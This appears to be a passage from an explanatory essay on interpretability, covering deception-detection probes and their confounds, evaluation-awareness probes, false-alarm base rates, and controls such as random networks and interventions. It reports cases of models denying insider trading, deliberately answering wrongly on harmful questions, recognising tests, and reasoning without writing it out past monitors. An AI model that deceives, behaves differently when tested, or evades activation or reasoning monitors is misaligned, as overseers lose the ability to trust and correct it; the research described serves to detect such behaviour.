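| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, some with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

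The probe trained on instructions performed below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. The performance of the probe trained on answers to the same prompt hardly changed, as expected, but that probe had a different confound. It almost always ranked wrong answers that followed instructions above right answers that didn't, probably because truthful answers are usually also the ones a chatbot is trained to give.

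The last row shows the researchers' own probe. They added training questions for which the prompt ordered a wrong answer, so that truth and obedience no longer went together. They acknowledge that this makes its perfect score in the third test unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 with characters is better evidence, because its training data contained no such characters. But removing known confounds does not rule out others. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly when tested against obedience and two other confounds, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

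### Which examples are lies?

A flat-earther character's claims count as lies in these results because the model would contradict them in its usual role. Someone who regards the character as fiction would not label them as lies, and a probe that scored badly under one definition might score well under the other.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Many apparent examples could be reflexes. For instance, a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may be responding to the name without aiming to mislead anyone.

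Role-play can also make deception hard to identify. In a test scenario used by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the model plays a trading bot that receives an insider tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. A denial might be deception, or the model might be continuing a story. In a similar scenario about a secret service agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer and also described its character's posture and steady voice, which suggests that it was writing fiction.

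A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. In other role-plays, telling Gemini that it could stop was almost always enough to make it stop. They conclude that Gemini may have been sincerely mistaken when it said it was Qwen.

*Liars' Bench* contains a setting that seemed to avoid these problems. The model gets a multiple-choice question and a warning that the right answer would help someone do harm. If the model then gets the question wrong when it can normally answer it, the researchers label the answer a lie. But in an early version of this test, Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately, so the answer was unlikely to deceive anyone.

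Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, examined the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered 129 two-choice questions of this kind. The threat of harm lowered its accuracy from 100% to 48.1%, about the level of guessing. Features for harm and refusal interacted to keep attention heads from attending to the right answer, and suppressing one refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. At least in this model, the wrong answers look more like a side effect of refusal than a plan to mislead.

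Some of the labels may also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the Llama 3.3 70B answers in this part of *Liars' Bench*. Its judgments conflicted with the answer key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest answers. If it was right about the lies, a perfect detector would appear to miss about a third of the answers labeled as lies. Poor results on such a test may therefore be due as much to wrong labels as to the probe.

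One alternative is to label answers by the model's written reasoning, as Cooney and colleagues did for their 13 models. They kept only answers where the reasoning stated the hidden belief. Such labels are more convincing, but they miss any deception that the model does not write down. They also favour detectors that read the reasoning. A language model that read it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, which the researchers attribute partly to this selection.

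### Does the model recognise a test?

A model that recognised safety tests could behave well in them and badly elsewhere, so researchers have also built probes for test recognition. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used the difference between mean activations in test contexts and in ordinary use. As controls, it compared its probes with random directions and with classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens. These controls don't test whether the probes are responding to format, which matters because many tests consist of multiple-choice questions, which users seldom write.

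*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated prompt format from purpose in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe learned to distinguish 1,076 questions in well-known benchmarks from 1,076 real user requests of similar length. Another model then rewrote user requests as benchmark questions. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

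| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| User requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Tone did not explain the result. When Devbunova had the requests rewritten in academic language without changing their format, the standard probe classified almost none of them as tests. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites accidentally included answers. Removing these raised the share classified as tests from 55–70% to about 95%, so the answers had partly hidden the effect of format.

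The standard probe clearly responded to format, but its 94.5% may not be mistakes about the model's state. A model could reasonably infer that a multiple-choice question is a test, even if it came from a real user. The labels record where a prompt came from, which may not match what the model inferred.

The second probe's success is also hard to interpret. It was trained and tested on prompts from the same four sources, so it could have learned to recognise the dialogue benchmark and the rewriting model's style. Testing it on prompts from new sources would show whether it had learned something more general. Devbunova concludes only that standard probes do not isolate test recognition, and leaves open whether models recognise tests.

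### What the label adds

The examples used to compute a direction determine it, even though researchers choose a label for it such as "test recognition" or "deception". Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways of saying a task was a test and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use. Pairing each test phrasing with each ordinary-use phrasing gave 36 contrasts with identical task text, and each contrast produced a difference of means for test recognition.

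Two directions computed from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions computed from different wordings averaged only 0.37. Each direction was measured very precisely, but much of it was specific to the wording. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) matched 16 pairs of prompts in style, length and topic, and says its probe is unlikely to have captured unrelated features. But Noël's directions differed even though the task text matched exactly, so such matching is not enough to establish what a direction represents.

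The wording chosen for ordinary use could reverse a conclusion about larger models. Noël scored four Qwen2.5 models by how well a direction separated test prompts from ordinary ones. The score rose with model size under one wording (a correlation of 0.94) and fell under another (−0.82). Four models are a small sample, but each wording gave a similar trend when Noël recomputed it on separate halves of the test prompts.

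Vocabulary was also a confound in the test prompts. A classifier that only counted words separated tests from ordinary requests with an AUC of 0.993, using words such as "choices" and "would" for tests and "write" and "message" for requests. A probe could therefore score well by tracking vocabulary. Other evaluations have found weaker results. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.661 over four benchmarks, and directions from contrasting prompts had medians of 0.45 to 0.56.

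### One true case in 10,000

Even a probe with the right label and an excellent AUC can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of deceptive conversations and flags 1% of harmless ones, and one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million conversations, 100 are deceptive, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Of its 10,094 flags, 95 are correct, or about 0.94%.

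In general, if a share $\pi$ of conversations is deceptive, and the probe flags a share $s$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

In a test set that is half deceptive, 99% of the same probe's flags would be correct. The AUC does not reflect this difference because it does not depend on $\pi$. When a state is rare, false alarms affect the share of correct flags much more than missed cases do. Lowering the detection rate from 95% to 73.2% reduces that share only from 0.94% to 0.73%, but keeping detection at 95% and lowering the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% raises it from 0.94% to 49%.

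Confounds make the problem worse because they make the false-alarm rate depend on what people use the model for. A probe that flags 1% of ordinary answers might flag half of fiction. If fiction made up 5% of conversations, the overall false-alarm rate would be about 3.5%, and fewer than 0.3% of flags would be correct.

Further independent checks with the same error rates can make the result much more reliable. Each check that flags a conversation multiplies the odds that it is deceptive by 95, so 47% of conversations flagged twice would be deceptive, and 99% of those flagged three times. But requiring three flags would catch only 86% of the deceptive conversations.

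But the checks must make different mistakes. Running the same probe again on the same text adds nothing. If a second probe caught 95% of the true cases but also confirmed half of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because both respond to fiction, only 1.8% of the conversations flagged by both would be deceptive. A person or a slower model reading the flagged conversations may be less likely to repeat the first probe's mistakes. They would have about 10,000 conversations to check instead of a million, and about one in 106 would be deceptive instead of one in 10,000.

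Repeated checks can also show whether a model deceives often, even if most single flags are unreliable. In a thousand conversations, a model that deceived in 10% of them would set off the probe in about 104, compared with about 10 for an honest model. This works only if the researcher knows the false-alarm rate for that kind of conversation. It would not work for a state that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, which would raise the flag rate only from 1% to 1.009%.

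### The case for imperfect probes

Probes take so little compute that they can run on every conversation. For each token, a linear probe on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B needs 4,096 multiplications, while the model itself needs about eight billion. The probe can therefore be used to select conversations for more demanding checks, and a high share of false alarms is tolerable for that purpose.

Cooney and colleagues consider current methods far from producing a lie detector that could support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a 95% probability that it has no hidden goal. They distinguish this from a weaker hope, that detectors could be one tool among many in an audit, which requires only a moderate signal. A probe that responds to misbehaviour in general could still be useful, even if it does not detect lying specifically. Smith and colleagues also expect a detector with any signal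 at all to be useful, but they want evidence that it works before anyone takes action with serious downsides because of it.

This defence is more convincing for some confounds than for others. A probe that responds to general misbehaviour will often flag something worth investigating, but one that responds to fiction or multiple-choice questions mainly creates extra work. Its flags add to other evidence only if they contain information the other evidence lacks.

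Reading a model's written reasoning currently works better in many tests, but it may become less reliable. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and considers this a reason to develop monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic already runs some of these monitors in production, based on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

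## How can one test whether an average reflects the computation?

Researchers cannot detect many of the errors described so far by looking only at the average. In *What does the mean mean?*, Tlaie, Shapcott and colleagues (2024) proposed a test that compares single trials with the average. If an average reflects something the brain uses, single trials should resemble the average for their own condition more than the average for another condition. Trials that more closely resemble their own condition's average should also lead to correct behaviour more often. The researchers call these two assumptions reliability and behavioural relevance, and they defined an index for each.

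### Specificity and relevance

The researchers first average each neuron's activity over all trials of a condition. This gives a template, a list with one number per neuron. If $r_i$ is the activity on trial $i$, its specificity index is

$$S_i = \text{corr}(r_i, \lambda_{\text{own}}) - \text{corr}(r_i, \lambda_{\text{other}})$$

where $\lambda_{\text{own}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{other}}$ are the templates for the trial's own condition and the other one, and corr is the correlation across neurons. The index runs from −2 to 2 and is zero when the trial resembles both templates equally. A high correlation with the right template means little by itself, because some neurons fire more than others whatever the stimulus, so every trial resembles every template to some extent.

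The relevance index compares correct and incorrect trials. If $A$ is the AUC for telling correct trials from incorrect ones by their specificity, the index is

$$\Omega = \max(A,\ 1-A)$$

so it is 0.5 when the two groups overlap completely and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Taking the larger value hides the direction of the effect. If closer matches went with mistakes and $A$ were 0.3, $\Omega$ would be 0.7, as it would be if closer matches went with success. It also pushes the index above 0.5 by chance. With 50 correct and 50 incorrect trials and no relationship between match and behaviour, $\Omega$ averages about 0.55.

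### Two experiments with mice

Both assumptions largely held in the first experiment, in which mice learned to lick when light activated between 5 and 150 neurons in the part of the cortex that processes touch. A third of the trials had no stimulation. Specificity was 0.13 and relevance 0.83. The researchers also simulated trials by drawing each neuron's activity at random from that neuron's values in the same condition. Real trials resembled the templates about as closely as the simulated ones did, as they should if each trial is a noisy copy of the average.

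The design of this experiment favoured the average. Tlaie and colleagues point out that the mice had in effect learned to count spikes in the recorded area. The researchers also pooled all stimulation strengths because there were few trials of each. Activating more neurons probably produces both a clearer response and more licks, which would raise the relevance index even if the match to the template had no effect of its own.

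In the second experiment, mice saw two striped patterns and turned a small wheel to centre the one with the higher contrast. The recordings covered 71 brain areas, and Tlaie and colleagues used classifiers to select the 14 whose activity was most informative about the stimulus or the mouse's choice. In these areas, the median correlation between single trials and their own template ranged from 0.56 to 0.89. But trials correlated almost as well with the wrong template, so specificity rarely exceeded 0.1. Relevance ranged from 0.51 to 0.66, which the researchers consider largely negligible. In most areas, both indices were much lower for difficult comparisons than for easy ones, although the mice also did well on the difficult ones.

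The 14 areas clearly carried information about the task, since the classifiers could extract it. Unlike a correlation with a template, a classifier can weight neurons differently and account for how they vary together. Correlation also ignores any change that raises or scales the activity of all neurons equally. In simulations with 200 neurons, specificity depended mainly on how much the neurons differed in their preferred stimulus, and very little on how noisy they were. The low indices are therefore evidence against one way of reading these areas, by matching their activity to an average pattern. The recordings also came from only one side of the brain, while the task required comparing both sides of the visual field.

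Keeping only the 10% of neurons that contributed most to specificity raised specificity but lowered relevance in most areas. In the stimulation experiment, reducing each trial to a few main patterns of activity raised specificity from 0.13 to 0.21 but lowered relevance from 0.83 to 0.52, close to chance. An analysis that makes trials look more like their average can therefore discard information that predicts behaviour.

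### Grouping trials before averaging

Specificity can also be low because the same stimulus produces several distinct responses, which a single average blends together. Tlaie and colleagues therefore sorted the trials into two clusters by the similarity of their neural activity and computed templates within each cluster. In the visual experiment, specificity rose sharply but relevance did not. The clusters may have reflected a real difference in brain state, such as one linked to movement or tiredness, that did not make the templates better at predicting the mouse's choice.

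In the stimulation experiment, grouping hardly changed specificity but sharply lowered relevance. Relevance can drop when the groups themselves separate successes from failures. If one group contains mostly strong responses and correct trials, and the other mostly weak responses and missed trials, little variation remains within each group to predict behaviour. Researchers who group their data should therefore report relevance both within groups and across all trials.

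The bilingual chatbot's averages were identical for matches and mismatches. Grouping the conversations by the user's language would solve this problem. Among English-speaking users, the average is (1, 1) for matches and (1, −1) for mismatches, and each conversation's activations equal the average for its group.

Results from real language models are mixed. *IDEEA* tested steering on questions that invite common misconceptions, and scored each model by its rate of true answers multiplied by its rate of informative ones. Steering attention heads with a single difference of means raised the score by 16% on average over six models. Steering the same kind of heads by choosing among differences between clusters raised it by 34%, but beat the single difference in only four of the six. With the single difference, 31% of Llama 2 7B's answers were refusals such as "I have no comment", which count as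 true but not informative. Using clusters reduced this to 8%.

By contrast, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found that grouping made it harder to distinguish right from wrong answers. They projected activations onto a few dimensions and compared each answer with the averages for right and wrong answers, which worked about as well as a trained classifier. Splitting each class into two or three clusters lowered performance by 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points. They conclude that each class forms a single cluster, in which case extra averages only add noise.

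A better fit within groups is partly automatic, because a clustering algorithm puts similar items together. It is fairer to judge a grouping by whether it improves predictions of behaviour on new inputs.

### A version for language models

No one seems to have applied the full test to a language model in this form, but a researcher could adapt it. The proposal below uses an invented three-unit layer in a model that must choose between "greet" and "greets". The two conditions are sentences with plural subjects and sentences with singular subjects.

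The researcher first sets some sentences aside and computes the averages from the rest. Suppose the averages are (4, 20, 1) for plural subjects and (0, 20, 3) for singular ones. The second unit is an outlier that is large on every input. A plural sentence from the set-aside group gives (3, 21, 2). Its cosine similarity is 0.997 with the plural average and 0.989 with the singular one, a difference of less than 0.01.

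Next, the researcher subtracts the mean of the two averages, (2, 20, 2), from all three vectors. The averages become (2, 0, −1) and (−2, 0, 1), and the new sentence becomes (1, 1, 0). Its cosines with the averages are now 0.63 and −0.63, so its specificity is 1.26. With two conditions, the averages are always exact opposites after this subtraction, and specificity is twice the cosine between the centered input and the difference of means.

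The researcher then does the same for the other plural sentences that were set aside, and compares the results with the model's answers:

| Sentence | Activation | After subtracting the mean | Specificity | Correct verb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 21, 1) | (2, 1, −1) | 1.83 | Yes |
| 2 | (3, 21, 2) | (1, 1, 0) | 1.26 | No |
| 3 | (3, 20, 3) | (1, 0, 1) | 0.63 | Yes |
| 4 | (1, 21, 2) | (−1, 1, 0) | −1.26 | No |

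Three of the four sentences match their own condition better. Of the four possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect sentence, the correct one has the higher specificity in three, so $A$ is 0.75. Unlike $\Omega$, $A$ shows the direction of the effect. A real study would need many more sentences, and could use the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs, which also varies among correct answers.

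Setting aside inputs for testing matters more once researchers subtract the mean. Suppose the two conditions do not differ at all, and the researcher computes each average from 50 inputs and then tests those same inputs. Each input makes up a fiftieth of its own condition's average and no part of the other condition's. In a layer with thousands of independent units, this overlap would give almost every input a specificity of about 0.20, higher than most values in the visual experiment. The definition that Tlaie and colleagues give does not exclude a trial from its own template. Including it adds little to specificity while the strong shared pattern remains in the data, but it could inflate specificity when researchers remove that pattern or split the trials into small groups.

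Near copies of an input must stay on the same side of the train-test split. Rana, who averaged activations over questions with the same answer, kept all questions about a given person, town or film together. Holding out a whole dataset is a harder test. Cho and colleagues found that classifiers trained on one set of questions had average AUCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other sets.

The conditions can be easy to tell apart even when specificity is small. Suppose a layer has 4,096 units with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the difference of means has length 8. Specificity averages only about 0.12, because most of each activation's length is noise. Yet it is positive for more than 99.9% of inputs, so later layers could distinguish the conditions almost perfectly. The share of inputs with positive specificity is therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

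Testing for relevance requires inputs of similar difficulty. A second noun between subject and verb, as in "the boys near the car", could both weaken the match with the average and cause errors. The match would then predict errors even if the model never used it, so the researcher should compare sentences with the same structure.

Rana's study includes most of these steps. Late in Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for 94% of new questions were closest to the average for the answer the model gave. This share was 6% to 8% across the four models when the answers were shuffled, and 11% to 18% when a representation of the question's spelling was used instead of activations. Among questions the models got wrong, the right answer's average tended to be closer when the model could still pick that answer from four options than when it could not, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.82.

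*CLUE* (2025) relates averages to success more directly, by averaging the changes in activations separately over successful and failed attempts at reasoning. It then compares each new attempt with both averages to predict whether it succeeded. But because the attempts are grouped by success, accurate predictions do not show that an average for another property, such as plural subjects, matters for behaviour.

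### A dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which tested many places in the scan without correcting for the number of tests, found some where the signal seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this experiment as a warning for research on neural networks. If a researcher tested each of the 131,072 units that AlKhamissi and colleagues recorded in Llama-3.1-8B at the usual 5% level, about 6,550 would appear to distinguish two conditions even if none did.

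Correcting for the number of tests fixes that problem, but a probe may still do just as well on an untrained network. In the paper's experiments on sentiment, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over the tokens of each of 1,000 passages from film reviews. They then trained a linear probe on each layer to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and every probe did far better than guessing. But when they repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, none of the trained model's layers did significantly better than the random copies.

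A network with random weights has learned nothing about films, but it still turns "awful" and "wonderful" into different activations. A probe can therefore learn to tell negative reviews from positive ones, and the average activations for the two will also differ. So comparing a result with guessing doesn't separate what the network computes from what is already in the words.

To compare a trained network with $B$ random ones, the paper uses

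$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Different random controls test different things. Shuffling the labels tests only whether a result is better than chance, while randomising all the weights tests whether training contributed to it. Keeping the trained word embeddings, which are the vectors the first layer receives, and randomising everything after them tests what the later layers add. The researchers used this last control on a probe that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the probe did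 clearly better on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones. Much of the apparent map was therefore already in the embeddings, but the later layers added to it.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. In many settings, descriptions of the features scored about equally well for both. But features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those in the trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Other measures do separate trained from random models. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that probes on the residual stream reached 94% accuracy in a trained model and 84% in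 a random one, so a reader who saw only the 94% would probably credit training with too much.

Comparing a model with a random network does not prove either that the model uses a property or that it ignores it. A model that fails to beat the random network may well use information that was already in the words.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should treat any explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error and stated alternative explanations. In the verb example, a researcher might claim that a difference of means tracks whether the subject is plural rather than sentence length. The researcher would recompute the difference on resampled sentences to see how much it varies, and test it on sentences where number and length are uncorrelated.

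More data cannot settle every such question. In one of the paper's examples, two components each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit with either component alone reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. To find out that both matter, a researcher has to set each component to 1 while the input is 0 and see the output change. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, from these demands.

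### An order of checks

Researchers can start with the checks that need the least computing. The first three checks below need only stored activations. Checks with random networks require running every input again, and interventions require a new run for each change to each input.

| Check | Error it catches | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Plot the distribution of readings over single inputs | An average produced by a few extreme inputs, or one that falls between two clusters | Differences in directions that the reading does not measure |
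| Measure directional agreement | Strong differences that cancel because they point different ways | Agreement that comes from shared wording or another confound |
| Compare subgroups, such as topics, lengths and answer labels | An effect present in only one group, or opposite effects in two | Groups that nobody thought to record, and chance differences between small groups |
| Repeat the analysis on random networks | Structure that comes from the words or the architecture | Information that training added but the model does not use |
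| Intervene on single inputs | A difference that accompanies the behaviour without affecting it | Effects hidden by backup components, and a wrong label for a direction that does have an effect |

If the distribution has two clusters, or the single differences disagree, the overall average may be the wrong thing to compare with a random network, and the researcher should first look for groups with their own averages. Any such groups need testing on new inputs, since a search through enough groupings will always turn up one that looks good. If the average fails the comparison with random networks, the researcher should still run the intervention, because the model may use information already in its word embeddings.

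For the intervention, the researcher changes one input at a time, as in patching a single pair of prompts, and reports both the average change and how many outputs changed. A control should move the activation equally far in a random direction. Rana tested this on questions that the models had answered wrongly, by adding the average activation for the right answer and subtracting the average for the answer given. Late in the network, this produced the right answer in 83% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Random moves of the same length often changed the reply but produced the right answer in only 2% to 4% of cases.

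Before the layer at which answers became readable, the same intervention corrected at most 1% of wrong answers. The averages are closer together there, so the moves were also smaller. Rana therefore compared moves of similar size, between 5% and 8% of the activation's length. These corrected at most 1% of wrong answers before answers became readable and 4% to 16% just after. This comparison is better evidence than the 97% that the model uses the averages, because a large change near the output could write the answer in directly.
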